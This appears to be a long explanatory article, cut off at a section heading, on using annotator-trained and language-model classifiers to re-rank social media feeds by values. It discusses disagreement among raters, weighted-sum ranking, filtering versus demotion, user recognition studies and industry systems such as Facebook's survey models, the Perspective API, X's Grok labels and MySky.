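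One test used 990 chatbot conversations, each rated by 60 people as safe, unsafe or unsure. The raters were grouped by background. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The calibration slope is ideally 1, and a slope below 1 means the model's probabilities are too extreme.

| Model | AUC | Average calibration slope |
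|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Random groups | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| One head per annotator | 0.70 | 1.11 |
| One head per background group | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Background described in the input | 0.73 | 1.07 |
| Group embeddings without the KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Full model | 0.76 | 1.02 |

The model does better with real groups than with random ones, so the groups carry information about the labels. The penalty adds little to the AUC but largely corrects the calibration. On all six datasets that Parappan and Henao tried, the full model beat the best alternative on the main measure of prediction, though only by 0.01 to 0.03.

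The results for groups based on reasons are harder to interpret. At test time, the researchers choose the group from the annotator's reason for the same label the model has to predict. Someone who writes about autonomy has probably opposed waking the boyfriend, so the reason partly reveals the label. This inflates the advantage over models that aren't given the group, but not over those that are. The reasons in this dataset, ValuePrism, are also a weak test of human disagreement because GPT-4 generated them and people only checked them.

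Parappan and Henao also measured how much of the disagreement about each item disappears when raters are compared only with others in their group. In the chatbot data, grouping by gender removed 2% of the disagreement, and grouping by five attributes together removed 51%. They conclude that combinations of attributes explain disagreement better than single ones. But the five attributes allow 120 combinations for 60 raters, so many groups will contain only one person, who has no one to disagree with. Some of the reduction is therefore automatic, and a comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much.

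In a feed, the main obstacle is that viewers can't give a reason for judging a post before they have seen it. Parappan and Henao suggest that users could choose values from a list, write a reason or supply facts about their background. The system could also make a prediction for each common group and report the range. In the football example, it could report 0.2 and 0.9 instead of 0.41, which hides the disagreement. But a ranking formula needs one number, and the range doesn't show which group this viewer will agree with on this post. New users can choose a group without having labelled anything, though the choice may be wrong for many posts.

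When the researchers trained the model on groups of reasons and tested it on Schwartz categories, it was well calibrated for common values but not for rare ones. Stimulation accounted for less than 0.1% of the annotations, too few to test.

Clustering reasons doesn't filter out errors either. If many annotators misread a definition in the same way, their similar reasons will form a cluster, and the classifier will make well-calibrated predictions of their mistaken labels. But a researcher who reads the reasons in that cluster can see what went wrong and remove the cluster or rewrite the definition.

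### When a category has a right answer

All four designs assume that the disagreement is worth keeping, but sometimes one side is wrong. Suppose the category is "contains a partisan insult", and only 30% of raters know that a nickname in the post is an insult. A model that reproduces the other raters' 0.2 repeats their mistake, and a majority vote would get this case wrong too. The example therefore supports using a clear definition and informed annotators, not averaging.

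The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2025) describes a distinction by Röttger and colleagues between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a set rule and are discouraged from using their personal views, while in descriptive annotation they are invited to use them. The codebook for anti-democratic attitudes is prescriptive, so a rater who sees both name-calling and exaggeration but gives a 1 for partisan animosity has made a mistake. Asking ordinary people how much caring they see in a post is closer to descriptive annotation.

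A prescriptive label is useful in practice because anyone can check it against the rule, and an author whose post moves down the feed can find out why. If every viewer has a personal score for partisan violence, nobody can tell whether the classifier has applied the definition correctly.

Labels collected for one purpose may not suit another. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit had certain features and others judged whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. People were less willing to report a violation than to report the features. Annotators asked only to describe posts may likewise mark more insults than they would if they knew the platform would hide the posts they marked.

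Perspectivists reply that few categories are as clear as they look. Even when labelling photographs, people disagree about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. Plank (2022) summed up the position in a keynote as "Human label variation is signal", though the same slides list lapses of attention among the sources of variation. So perspectivists don't have to accept every label. Fleisig and colleagues say that a painting of a bird might reasonably be a "painting" or a "bird" but not a "cat", and that researchers should state such limits openly, since otherwise whoever is in the majority sets them.

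They also point out that most perspectivist papers still test their models against majority labels. Davani and colleagues do this in their main hate-speech comparison. Such a test can't show that a model has captured a minority view, and it can make ordinary classifiers look better than they are. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier whose AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test properly counts the labels of people outside the majority.

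Designers still have to decide which categories should use personal scores. Alexandria's library includes accuracy, and a model that predicts each user's judgement of accuracy would give high scores to false posts that the user already believes. Fleisig and colleagues make the same point about misinformation in general. Personal scores suit caring much better, because users who turn it up are asking for posts that they will recognise as caring.

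Many value labels need both approaches. A clearer codebook could settle the dispute over the solar storm post, but probably not the one over the football player. A researcher could clarify the codebook, collect the labels again and then train a model to predict which people see which values in the posts they still disagree about.

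## From value scores to an ordered feed

A classifier may give each post as many as 19 value scores, but a feed needs a single order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues multiply each value score by the weight the user has set for that value and add up the products:

post's total = Σ (value score × user's weight)

The value scores run from 0 to 6. Users set the weights with sliders, which move between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.25 and start at 0. The post with the highest total comes first, and posts with equal totals stay in the order X gave them.

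### Adding up the scores

This example uses post A about the hospital lifts, post B about the parking rule, and a new post C, in which a baker announces that her great-grandfather's rye bread has won a national prize. Ana wants more caring, slightly more tradition and less achievement in her feed. Ben mainly wants achievement.

| | Caring | Achievement | Tradition | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
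| Ana's weights | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | | |
| Ben's weights | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | | |
| Post A (hospital lifts) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Post B (parking rule) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post C (prize bread) | 0 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 8 |

Ana sees the posts in the order A, B, C, and Ben sees C, A, B. Ana likes tradition, but the baker's post ranks below a complaint about parking in her feed because it loses three points for achievement and gains only one for tradition.

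Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves the order unchanged. If Ana moves just one slider, a weight of 0.25 gives her the same feed as a weight of 1. Most posts score 0 on any given value, so with one slider most posts tie, and tied posts stay in X's order.

Adding up the weighted scores also favours posts that express several values weakly. Suppose Ana gives caring, dependability, universal concern and tolerance a weight of 1 each. A company's post thanking its "wonderful, diverse team" might score 2 on all four, for a total of 8. A man's account of giving his brother a kidney might score 6 for caring and 0 for the other three. The company's post ranks first, although Ana would probably find the man's far more caring.

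Those four values are close together on Schwartz's circle, so many posts that express one will express another. A user who raises all four may have a single wish, but the formula counts it four times. Also, if GPT-4o typically misses each value by 1.3 points, as estimated earlier, and the errors are independent, a sum of four scores will typically be off by 2.6 points, which is more than the gap between the two posts.

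The problem is probably worse in Alexandria, which uses the same formula with scores from 0 to 2, so three weak expressions outrank a strong one. In an experiment by Kolluri and colleagues, people with access to the full library weighted about 38 of its 78 values on average. With that many values in the sum, a post can rank high by expressing many of them weakly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a sign of this in their data. When users re-ranked their feeds, the average strength of values rose across values because the formula promoted posts that were rich in values generally.

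Squaring the scores before adding them would reduce the effect, since four 2s would then give 16 and a single 6 would give 36. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum can't express every preference, such as a user wanting caring and societal security only in political posts. They kept the simple formula because it is easy to interpret and common in industry.

### Other ways to combine the scores

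Under strict priority, users rank their values, and a lower value counts only when two posts tie on all the higher ones. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues decided against this because Schwartz argues that the trade-offs among all of a person's values describe that person better than the top few values do. However, *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), which applies strict priority to a different machine learning problem, argues that people find it much easier to rank goals than to give them exact weights.

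However, strict priority can let a tiny difference decide everything. If caring comes first and tolerance second, a post with scores of 5 and 0 beats one with 4 and 6, although a single point is within the classifier's usual error. The standard remedy is to treat small differences as ties. The 2025 paper gives typical margins of 1% to 5% of the scale, but on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 6, the smallest possible difference is already 17%. The margin would have to be at least one point, and that can produce a loop:

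| | Caring (first priority) | Tolerance (second priority) |
|---|---|---|
| Post P | 5 | 0 |
| Post Q | 4 | 2 |
| Post R | 3 | 4 |

P and Q have caring scores within a point of each other, so Q's higher tolerance score places it above P. R ranks above Q for the same reason. But P ranks above R on caring, so no order satisfies all three comparisons.

A threshold divides posts into two classes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment on X that used one. A language model picked out the political posts and counted how many of the eight anti-democratic attitudes each one expressed. One version of the feed moved posts with four or more far down. This rule is easy to explain, but it treats similar posts very differently, because a post with three of the attitudes keeps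 its place while a post with four moves far down.

A platform would probably want to combine value scores with engagement. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues left engagement out of their formula because X had already selected the posts for it, but they note that it could be added as another weighted term. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute. They report that platforms' ranking formulas often have hundreds of terms or adjustments besides the predicted reactions, so a value score would fit in easily.

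The effect of the value scores on the feed's order depends on the size of their weight. In the earlier engagement example, a weight of 0.01 per point of caring was just enough to put post A above post B. A much smaller weight would only change the order of posts that the engagement model already rates about equally.

A large weight may reduce engagement, at least at first. Many workshop participants had found that posts with higher quality scores attracted less engagement. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, and their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before launch, which would show the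 loss and miss the later gain. These results concern clickbait and similar material, so a weight on caring or tradition might not have the same long-term effect.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model interviews users about the feed they want and writes a detailed description. A broad relevance filter then removes posts that are off-topic or that the user has ruled out, and a separate prompt rates the remaining posts from 0 to 1 for quality. For one user who wanted unbiased news, the top ratings went to posts such as short summaries of verified facts with a link to a reputable source.

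The researchers found that a single prompt didn't work well for both tasks. It gave high ratings to posts on topics the user had excluded if the posts met the user's other criteria. A weighted sum has the same weakness. Even if a user gives achievement the lowest possible weight, −1, a boastful post that scores 6 for achievement can have a positive total if it also scores 6 for caring and 3 for dependability.

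### Removing posts or moving them down

*Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) studied how people choose between filters and weights. Seven participants built their own feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply ranking algorithms. They treated filters as firm rules and weights as matters of degree. One participant preferred filters because their effect was "binary", while another relied almost entirely on weights, to avoid missing something.

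Filters in that study matched authors and keywords. With a value classifier, the fear of missing something is even more reasonable, because most posts don't express any particular value. Suppose a user wants to remove posts that express dominance, and 2% of 1,000 posts do. The classifier detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It removes 18 posts correctly and 49 by mistake, so nearly three quarters of the removed posts should have stayed. The table compares this with a more common category and with a stricter cut-off, using invented error rates:

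| Per 1,000 posts | Correctly removed | Wrongly removed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% qualify; 90% detected, 5% false alarms | 18 | 49 | 2 |
| 10.6% qualify; 90% detected, 5% false alarms | 95 | 45 | 11 |
| 2% qualify; 60% detected, 0.5% false alarms | 12 | 5 | 8 |

The 10.6% is the share of posts in participants' feeds that met Piccardi and colleagues' threshold before the experiment changed the feeds. The same classifier would do much better on that category than on a rare one. The last row shows that a stricter cut-off can also help, but it misses more posts.

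*Compass* (2026) describes two video-feed systems whose designers made that choice. The systems labelled videos as ones a user wanted to see more of or to avoid, and filtered out the ones to avoid. For a field study with 15 people, the researchers raised the cut-offs to between 0.40 and 0.46 because they had found that precision was preferable when the systems acted on the labels.

Down-ranking uses the same classifier, so it makes the same mistakes, but they do less damage because the 49 wrongly flagged posts stay in the feed, and someone who keeps scrolling will reach them. A ranking can also move a post by an amount that depends on its score, so a borderline post drops only a few places.

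The effect of moving a post down the feed depends on how far people scroll. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed participants only the top 20 of about 270 posts, so ranking a post 21st or lower had the same effect as deleting it. Piccardi and colleagues also deleted no posts, but when they moved flagged posts down the feed, participants with these feeds saw 91.2% fewer of them than the control group did.

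Jia and colleagues compared the two approaches. They randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to conditions, most of which involved reading 60 political posts in a mock feed. Two researchers had labelled the posts by hand, so classifier errors could not affect the results. One feed moved anti-democratic posts to the bottom, another replaced them with pro-democratic ones, and a third blurred them behind a warning. Compared with an engagement ranking, moving the posts down reduced hostility to the other party by 5.0 points on a 101-point scale, and replacing them reduced it by 4.5. The difference between these reductions could easily be due to chance.

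The warnings had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance, and made people more likely to feel that the platform threatened their freedom of speech. The other two feeds didn't raise this concern. People may object to warnings because they can see them, whereas they can't tell when a post is missing.

### Can users recognise the result?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested this in two studies. In the first, mentioned earlier, 141 people filled in the values questionnaire and then compared four pairs of unlabelled feeds, built from posts in their own For You feeds. In each pair, one feed used X's own ranking and the other was ranked by a single value. The four values were those the person held most strongly, leaving out any that no post in the pool expressed. Participants saw the value's definition and chose the feed they thought contained more content reflecting it.

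Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of 564 trials, where guessing would give 50%. If people either recognise the feed or guess at random, they recognised it in 52% of trials. About 37% of participants got all four of their trials right, compared with the 6% expected from guessing.

The results varied widely between values:

| Value | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 4 | 100% |
| Rule conformity | 16 | 94% |
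| Preservation of nature | 10 | 90% |
| Caring | 39 | 90% |
| Universal concern | 55 | 89% |
| Self-directed thoughts | 84 | 73% |
| Self-directed actions | 71 | 62% |
| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47% |

The figure for dominance comes from only four trials, so it is weak evidence. The low figure for interpersonal conformity may be partly due to how the value is defined. It means avoiding upsetting other people, and a post can express that just by being inoffensive, which is hard to notice in a feed.

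The second study let 250 people set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could change one to five of them, or all 19. They adjusted their own feed until they were satisfied, then made four comparisons using new posts, this time saying which feed used their weights. People who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had changed more were right 61.5% of the time. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize their feed, they recognized it in 45% of trials after changing one slider and 23% after changing more.

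The drop is plausible, since users with several sliders have to look for several things at once, but the evidence for it is weaker than the two percentages suggest. The planned test for a steady decline with each extra slider was not significant (p = 0.14). The researchers found a significant difference only when they then compared one slider with more than one (p = 0.02), though a pilot study had shown a similar drop. Recognition did not fall much further beyond the second slider.

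Even with one slider, people did slightly worse than in the first study. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the task was harder because participants could lower a value as well as raise it, and could choose the size of the weight. With one slider, the size of the weight doesn't affect the order, so it can't be the reason, but lowering a value could be. If three of X's top 20 posts express achievement and a user turns achievement down, the new top 20 will still contain the other 17. The two feeds are then almost the same, so even a perfect classifier wouldn't make them easy to tell apart.

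X's order might also reflect some of the user's preferences, which would make it a harder comparison than a random one. To check this, the researchers ran a smaller test with 69 people, replacing X's order with a random shuffle. Participants with one slider were right 71.1% of the time, about the same as before. Those with all 19 were right 69.4% of the time, compared with 61.0% against X's order. This fits the idea that X's ranking already reflects a little of what users ask for, but with such small groups the difference could be due to chance.

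Kolluri and colleagues ran a similar test on Alexandria with language models as judges. Given the values a user had selected, three models picked the value-ranked feed 71.3% of the time on average, ranging from 61% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 77% for a Gemini model. This suggests the ranking follows the selected values to some extent, but it doesn't show that users would notice, because language models may interpret values in similar ways.

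### Recognising a feed and wanting it

People can recognise a feed without liking it. The easiest feed to recognise would contain only strong expressions of one value, and 20 posts in a row about devotion to one's family could soon become tiresome. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' interviews, one participant raised achievement to see posts about AI, and also got posts about a motivational speaker. That participant liked the speaker, but someone who didn't might correctly identify the feed with more achievement and still be disappointed by it.

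Popowski and colleagues directly measured which of two custom feeds people preferred. All 400 participants first described a feed in their own words, and about half then took part in the interview with the language model. Of those, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their own description, and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and 50% of those in the description feed. Some who preferred the description feed found the interview feed "extremely repetitive". The result doesn't show that people prefer a custom feed to a platform's ordinary ranking.

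Nobody has settled that question for value-ranked feeds either. In Kolluri and colleagues' interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library of values to a shorter list, but it is still unknown whether they would go back to X's ranking after a few weeks. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' participants used the sliders in only one session.

Recognition also doesn't measure whether a feed is good for its readers, and a ranking can affect people who don't notice it. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. The figure includes control groups whose feeds kept X's order, so it overstates how many people missed a real change. Even so, re-ranking the feeds changed how warmly participants felt towards the other party.

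### What the platform has already selected

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how far value ranking departs from X's order, using 188 feeds from the 47 people who could change all 19 sliders. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.06, so about 53 of every 100 pairs kept their order and 47 swapped. Tau for individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

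The tau of about 0 supports the claim that re-ranking greatly changes the order of posts X has already selected. It doesn't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, because a random shuffle or a classifier that made enough mistakes would also give a tau of about 0. Cunningham and colleagues warn more generally that the correlation between engagement and quality among posts a ranking has already selected can be very different from the correlation among all available posts. X may have favoured some of a user's values when it chose the few hundred posts in the pool, and comparing the order within the pool can't detect that.

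The pool also limits what users can get. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worked with between about 150 and 270 posts at a time, and Alexandria collects about 70. If none of those posts expresses humility, raising the weight on humility won't bring any into the feed. Piccardi and colleagues ran into this limit when they wanted to show some participants more anti-democratic posts, and had to take them from other participants' feeds.

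A platform could avoid the problem by using value scores earlier, when it selects candidates from everything available. Outsiders can do something similar on Bluesky. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a Bluesky feed of academic papers, points out that a custom feed there can draw on every post on the network, while a browser extension can only use the posts the platform sends. But even a large pool can contain too few suitable posts. Popowski and colleagues drew on up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, and one participant who asked for Star Wars still got posts that seemed unrelated to it.

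Re-ranking may also change the pool. If a user who increases the weight on caring starts to like and reply to more posts about caring, X's engagement model could learn to select more of them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise this possibility, but testing it would require following people for much longer than one session.

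## Rating-trained classifiers in working services

For years, companies have ranked live feeds with models trained on people's judgements. They have mostly asked people about something broader than individual values like caring or tradition, such as whether a post is good for the world, a video was worth watching or a comment is rude. Some of the answers aren't value labels. For example, a viewer who says that a video matches their interests is describing their own taste, and two viewers can answer differently even if they agree on what the video expresses.

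### Facebook's "bad for the world" model

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times article by Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), reports that users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and moved those posts down the feed.

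In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first version had, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it. The cancellation mentioned earlier therefore applied only to the strong demotion.

The second test changed both the number of posts and the strength of the demotion, so it doesn't show which change kept visits from falling. Roose and colleagues don't say how large the drop in the first test was or how long the tests ran. An early loss can be temporary, as it was at YouTube, so Facebook may have rejected the stronger version over a drop that would have disappeared.

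The survey question is also hard to interpret. People may rate a useful report of a flood as bad for the world because the flood itself was bad, so a model trained on their answers could learn to demote bad news. Cunningham and colleagues note that former employees have said Facebook chose the question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. They add that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. If Facebook did this, it used the survey mainly to show user support for a decision it had already made.

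Facebook's staff also built a classifier for "hate bait", meaning posts that break no rule but attract many hateful comments. The company used it only in groups, not on pages. Two people told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had found it would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, disputed this. He said that wider use could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that opponents could hurt a page by spamming it with abuse. Rosen's objection is good whatever the company's motive, because the label depends on what other people write under the post.

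### Quality ratings and surveys across the industry

Google uses paid raters to judge search results, and Facebook has had professional raters score posts by whether they inform, connect or entertain. YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist or authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give such quality scores substantial weight. The platform staff and researchers at their workshop generally believed that using many of these scores keeps users coming back in the long run.

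The public evidence for that belief is narrower. In the Facebook experiment described earlier, which gave some users a feed with fewer quality terms, most of the effect came from switching off the terms for clickbait and for "ad farms", which are sites built to show advertisements. People may well tire of a feed full of such links, but that doesn't show they would stay longer on a platform that promoted compassion or tradition.

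Surveys reach people whom other signals miss. A small minority of users accounts for most likes and most use of controls, and organised groups can manipulate both, whereas a platform can show a survey to a random sample of users. YouTube asks viewers what they thought of a video and has trained a model to predict everyone's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive". Both can be true, since the workshop drew on large companies that could afford to collect and model the answers.

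*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a sparse but direct reflection of users' true satisfaction. The workshop's participants had found the answers less straightforward. People respond differently when asked "Does this post make you angry?" than when asked whether it would make others angry. They also rarely choose anything below a 4 on five-point scales, so YouTube once offered "not good" followed by four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

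The predictions can also be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still change a feed when they affect millions of rankings. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

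### Meta's newer survey models

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since built models on two other questions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes another, which Meta tested on a large, unnamed video platform.

| | Interest model | Return model |
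|---|---|---|
| Who answered | A random sample of Reels viewers every day | Users in 18 countries, who gave 63,708 answers |
| What they judged, on a five-point scale | How well the video matched their interests | How likely they were to return for more posts like it |
| What Meta trained | An extra layer that uses the main ranking model's predictions | A logistic regression on predicted reactions, past behaviour and facts about the video |
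| What changed | A modest boost for high scores and a demotion for low ones | A fixed boost above 0.76 and a growing demotion below 0.38 |
| Test | More than 10 million users | 14 days |
| Reported results | Engagement up 5.2%, low survey ratings down 6.84% | Visits per user up 0.03%, reported content down 1.36% |

The interest model replaced a rule that predicted people's interests from their behaviour. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%, precision from 48.3% to 63.2% and recall from 45.4% to 66.1%. These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests. A rule that always predicted "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The new model is an improvement, but part of the gain reflects how poor the old rule was.

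Both models predict survey answers largely from existing information, including predicted likes and other reactions, so they mostly learn which reactions go with a good answer. Neither model has to identify what a video expresses. If two videos attract the same audience and the same reactions, such a model may be unable to tell them apart, even if one is kind and the other cruel.

The question about returning comes closest to what the company wants to know. A model predicting who would come back the next day was 78% accurate without people's answers to this question and 83% accurate with them. Adding answers about interests, or about whether a video was worth the viewer's time, made no significant difference. Meta nevertheless reports that ranking by predicted interest improved retention. Both can be true, because changing everyone's feed can improve retention even if a single answer about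 interests doesn't significantly help identify who will return.

Bakhshi and colleagues argue that their method brings recommendations closer to users' stated interests and values. But someone who watches videos compulsively and wishes they didn't could truthfully answer "very likely". The gain in visits is also tiny, about one extra visit in 3,300, and the researchers acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish longer-term value for users. The drop in reported content is better evidence that people found the new feed less objectionable.

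It is unclear how much these scores affect the ordinary Reels feed. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions, including how long someone will watch and whether they will like, skip or hide a reel. All ten concern behaviour rather than survey answers, though Meta describes the list as partial.

### The Perspective API

The Perspective API scores comments for other companies' websites, so the people who use its labels didn't design them. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 after working with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists three uses: warning people as they write a comment, sorting comments for moderators and helping readers find relevant ones. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that The New York Times,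 Vox Media and the comment service OpenWeb built it into their systems.

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave the discussion. However, the instructions for raters let them mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. A crude joke that amuses everyone in a thread isn't toxic under the definition, but a rater could label it toxic for rudeness alone. A publisher who reads the documentation therefore expects the model to apply a stricter rule than the one it learned from the raters.

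The second part of the definition is also doubtful as a description of how people behave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on them. An insult makes some readers leave and others stay to reply, so an annotator who sees only the text has to guess which readers to consider.

Jigsaw released a lot of data, including about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform for a public competition. But Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw had not documented who the API's annotators were or how they worked. Researchers discovered that the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Outsiders could measure this bias but could not trace it to particular raters or data.

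The scores run from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities, but Jigsaw normalised them on a set in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on that set, so that such comments are toxic four times out of five. If only 5% of the comments on a news site are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of

(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 4/19

or a probability of 17%. This doesn't matter if the site only sorts comments by toxicity, because their order stays the same. It matters a great deal if the site hides everything above 0.8 in the belief that four fifths of it is toxic.

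Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing a log of changes or letting customers stay on an old version. When researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts for language models with a later version of the API, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Some retraining is necessary because new slurs and coded insults appear, but a publisher with a fixed cut-off could end up hiding far fewer comments without having changed its policy.

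When the API closes at the end of December, Jigsaw won't directly help customers move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published the API's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can still study how it behaved. A publisher that needs scores for new comments will have to find another classifier and choose new cut-offs.

### Language-model scores in X's code

Besides the engagement formula, X's published code contains a service called Grox that classifies posts. X says Grox's tasks include detecting spam, sorting posts into categories and enforcing X's rules. Aras's *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, which draws on a developer's reading of the May 2026 release, reports that Grox also gives each post a quality score and a "slop score". A separate scorer rates replies from 0 to 3, taking the surrounding conversation into account.

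That release left out the prompts, so outsiders couldn't see what counted as quality or slop, or whether anyone had checked the scores against human labels. It also didn't show how the scores affected the live feed. The scores' names resemble value categories, but a post could get a high quality score for being informative, original or merely well written.

A later addition is more clearly connected to ranking. According to Mick, X now uses its language model Grok to label posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says that predicted replies don't count towards the score of a post with the reply label. Since the release in early December 2026, the system has looked up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts when it builds a feed. Mick couldn't confirm that the penalty is active, because one switch is missing from the public code, but thinks it probably is.

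The effect could be large. In the example with the August weights, the complaint about parking scored 0.12, of which 0.10 came from predicted replies. If its author had added "Agree? Tell me below" and Grok had labelled the post as fishing for replies, its score would have fallen to 0.02, below the 0.075 of the post about hospital lifts.

Such a label corrects the engagement signal instead of adding a value to the formula. A reply normally counts as a sign of interest, and the label marks posts where replies are a poor sign of it. This task is more modest than scoring posts for caring, and people can judge whether a post asks for replies largely from its wording. But Grok still has to distinguish bids for attention from sincere questions. If the woman in post A asks whether anyone else can drive on Thursday, she needs replies, and a mistaken label would make her request harder to find.

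### MySky

MySky is a Bluesky feed from 2026 that combines predicted engagement with a score for how constructive a post seems. It grew out of the field experiment in which Jonathan Stray and colleagues re-ranked feeds with Perspective scores. Stray and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, present MySky in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026).

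*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that "constructive" includes anger and strong disagreement if they help people relate to one another across a difference, but excludes conflict that only produces another round of reactions. Reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise the score, while generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it.

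These signals don't quite match the definition. In one version of post A, the woman calls the politicians who cancelled the hospital bus "clowns". The post may bring together neighbours from both parties who need the bus, which would make it constructive under the definition. But the insult and the outrage would lower its score, because the classifiers read the text, not the neighbours' responses. To address this, MySky plans in the longer term to also look at who responds well to a post and where those people sit in the social network. The plan allows for differences between places, such as Philadelphia and Karachi, in which divisions matter.

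Users can change the feed at each of its three stages:

- **Sources:** how much to draw on accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics they have engaged with, and popular posts, and how far back to look
- **Ranking:** how much weight to give to engagement, constructiveness and politics
- **Diversification:** penalties for repeating an author or a topic

Because the source shares add up to 100%, raising one lowers the others. A panel also explains why a particular post appeared.

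A published screenshot shows weights of 0.50 for both engagement and constructiveness. Suppose the feed adds the weighted scores. If post A scores 0.4 for engagement and 0.9 for constructiveness, and the parking complaint scores 0.8 and 0.3, post A ranks higher, with a total of 0.65 against 0.55. If a user changes the weights to 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, the complaint ranks higher, with 0.70 against 0.50. Unlike a slider for a value such as humility, these two controls affect nearly every post, so their effect should be easier to notice.

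Many users may never touch these controls. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, no more than a few percent of users change any ranking control other than whom they follow. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. People who install MySky have already sought out a different feed, so they may be more willing to experiment.

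Tech and Social Cohesion reported that more than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026. In September, DiResta and Kramer reported more than 60,000 daily active users, which is a stronger claim because a service can have many users who rarely open it. By either count, a feed with a rating-trained score can attract a sizeable audience without a platform imposing it. It is unclear whether constructiveness attracted these users, because MySky also offers a personalised feed, control over sources and a way to see more or less politics.

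Its current constructiveness score builds on the Perspective classifiers. If the score still relies on the live Perspective API, its makers must replace those classifiers before the API closes, and the switch could change people's feeds.

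## What re-ranked feeds do to their users

Several experiments have re-ranked people's feeds using scores for hostile or constructive posts, then surveyed the participants. Most measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and towards the other. Researchers usually measure warmth with a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made people warmer towards the other party by about five points after a few minutes with a mock feed, and by about two points after a week on X. In a much longer experiment on three platforms, the change was smaller, and participants also reported slightly worse experiences.

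### A mock feed ranked by hand, then by GPT-4

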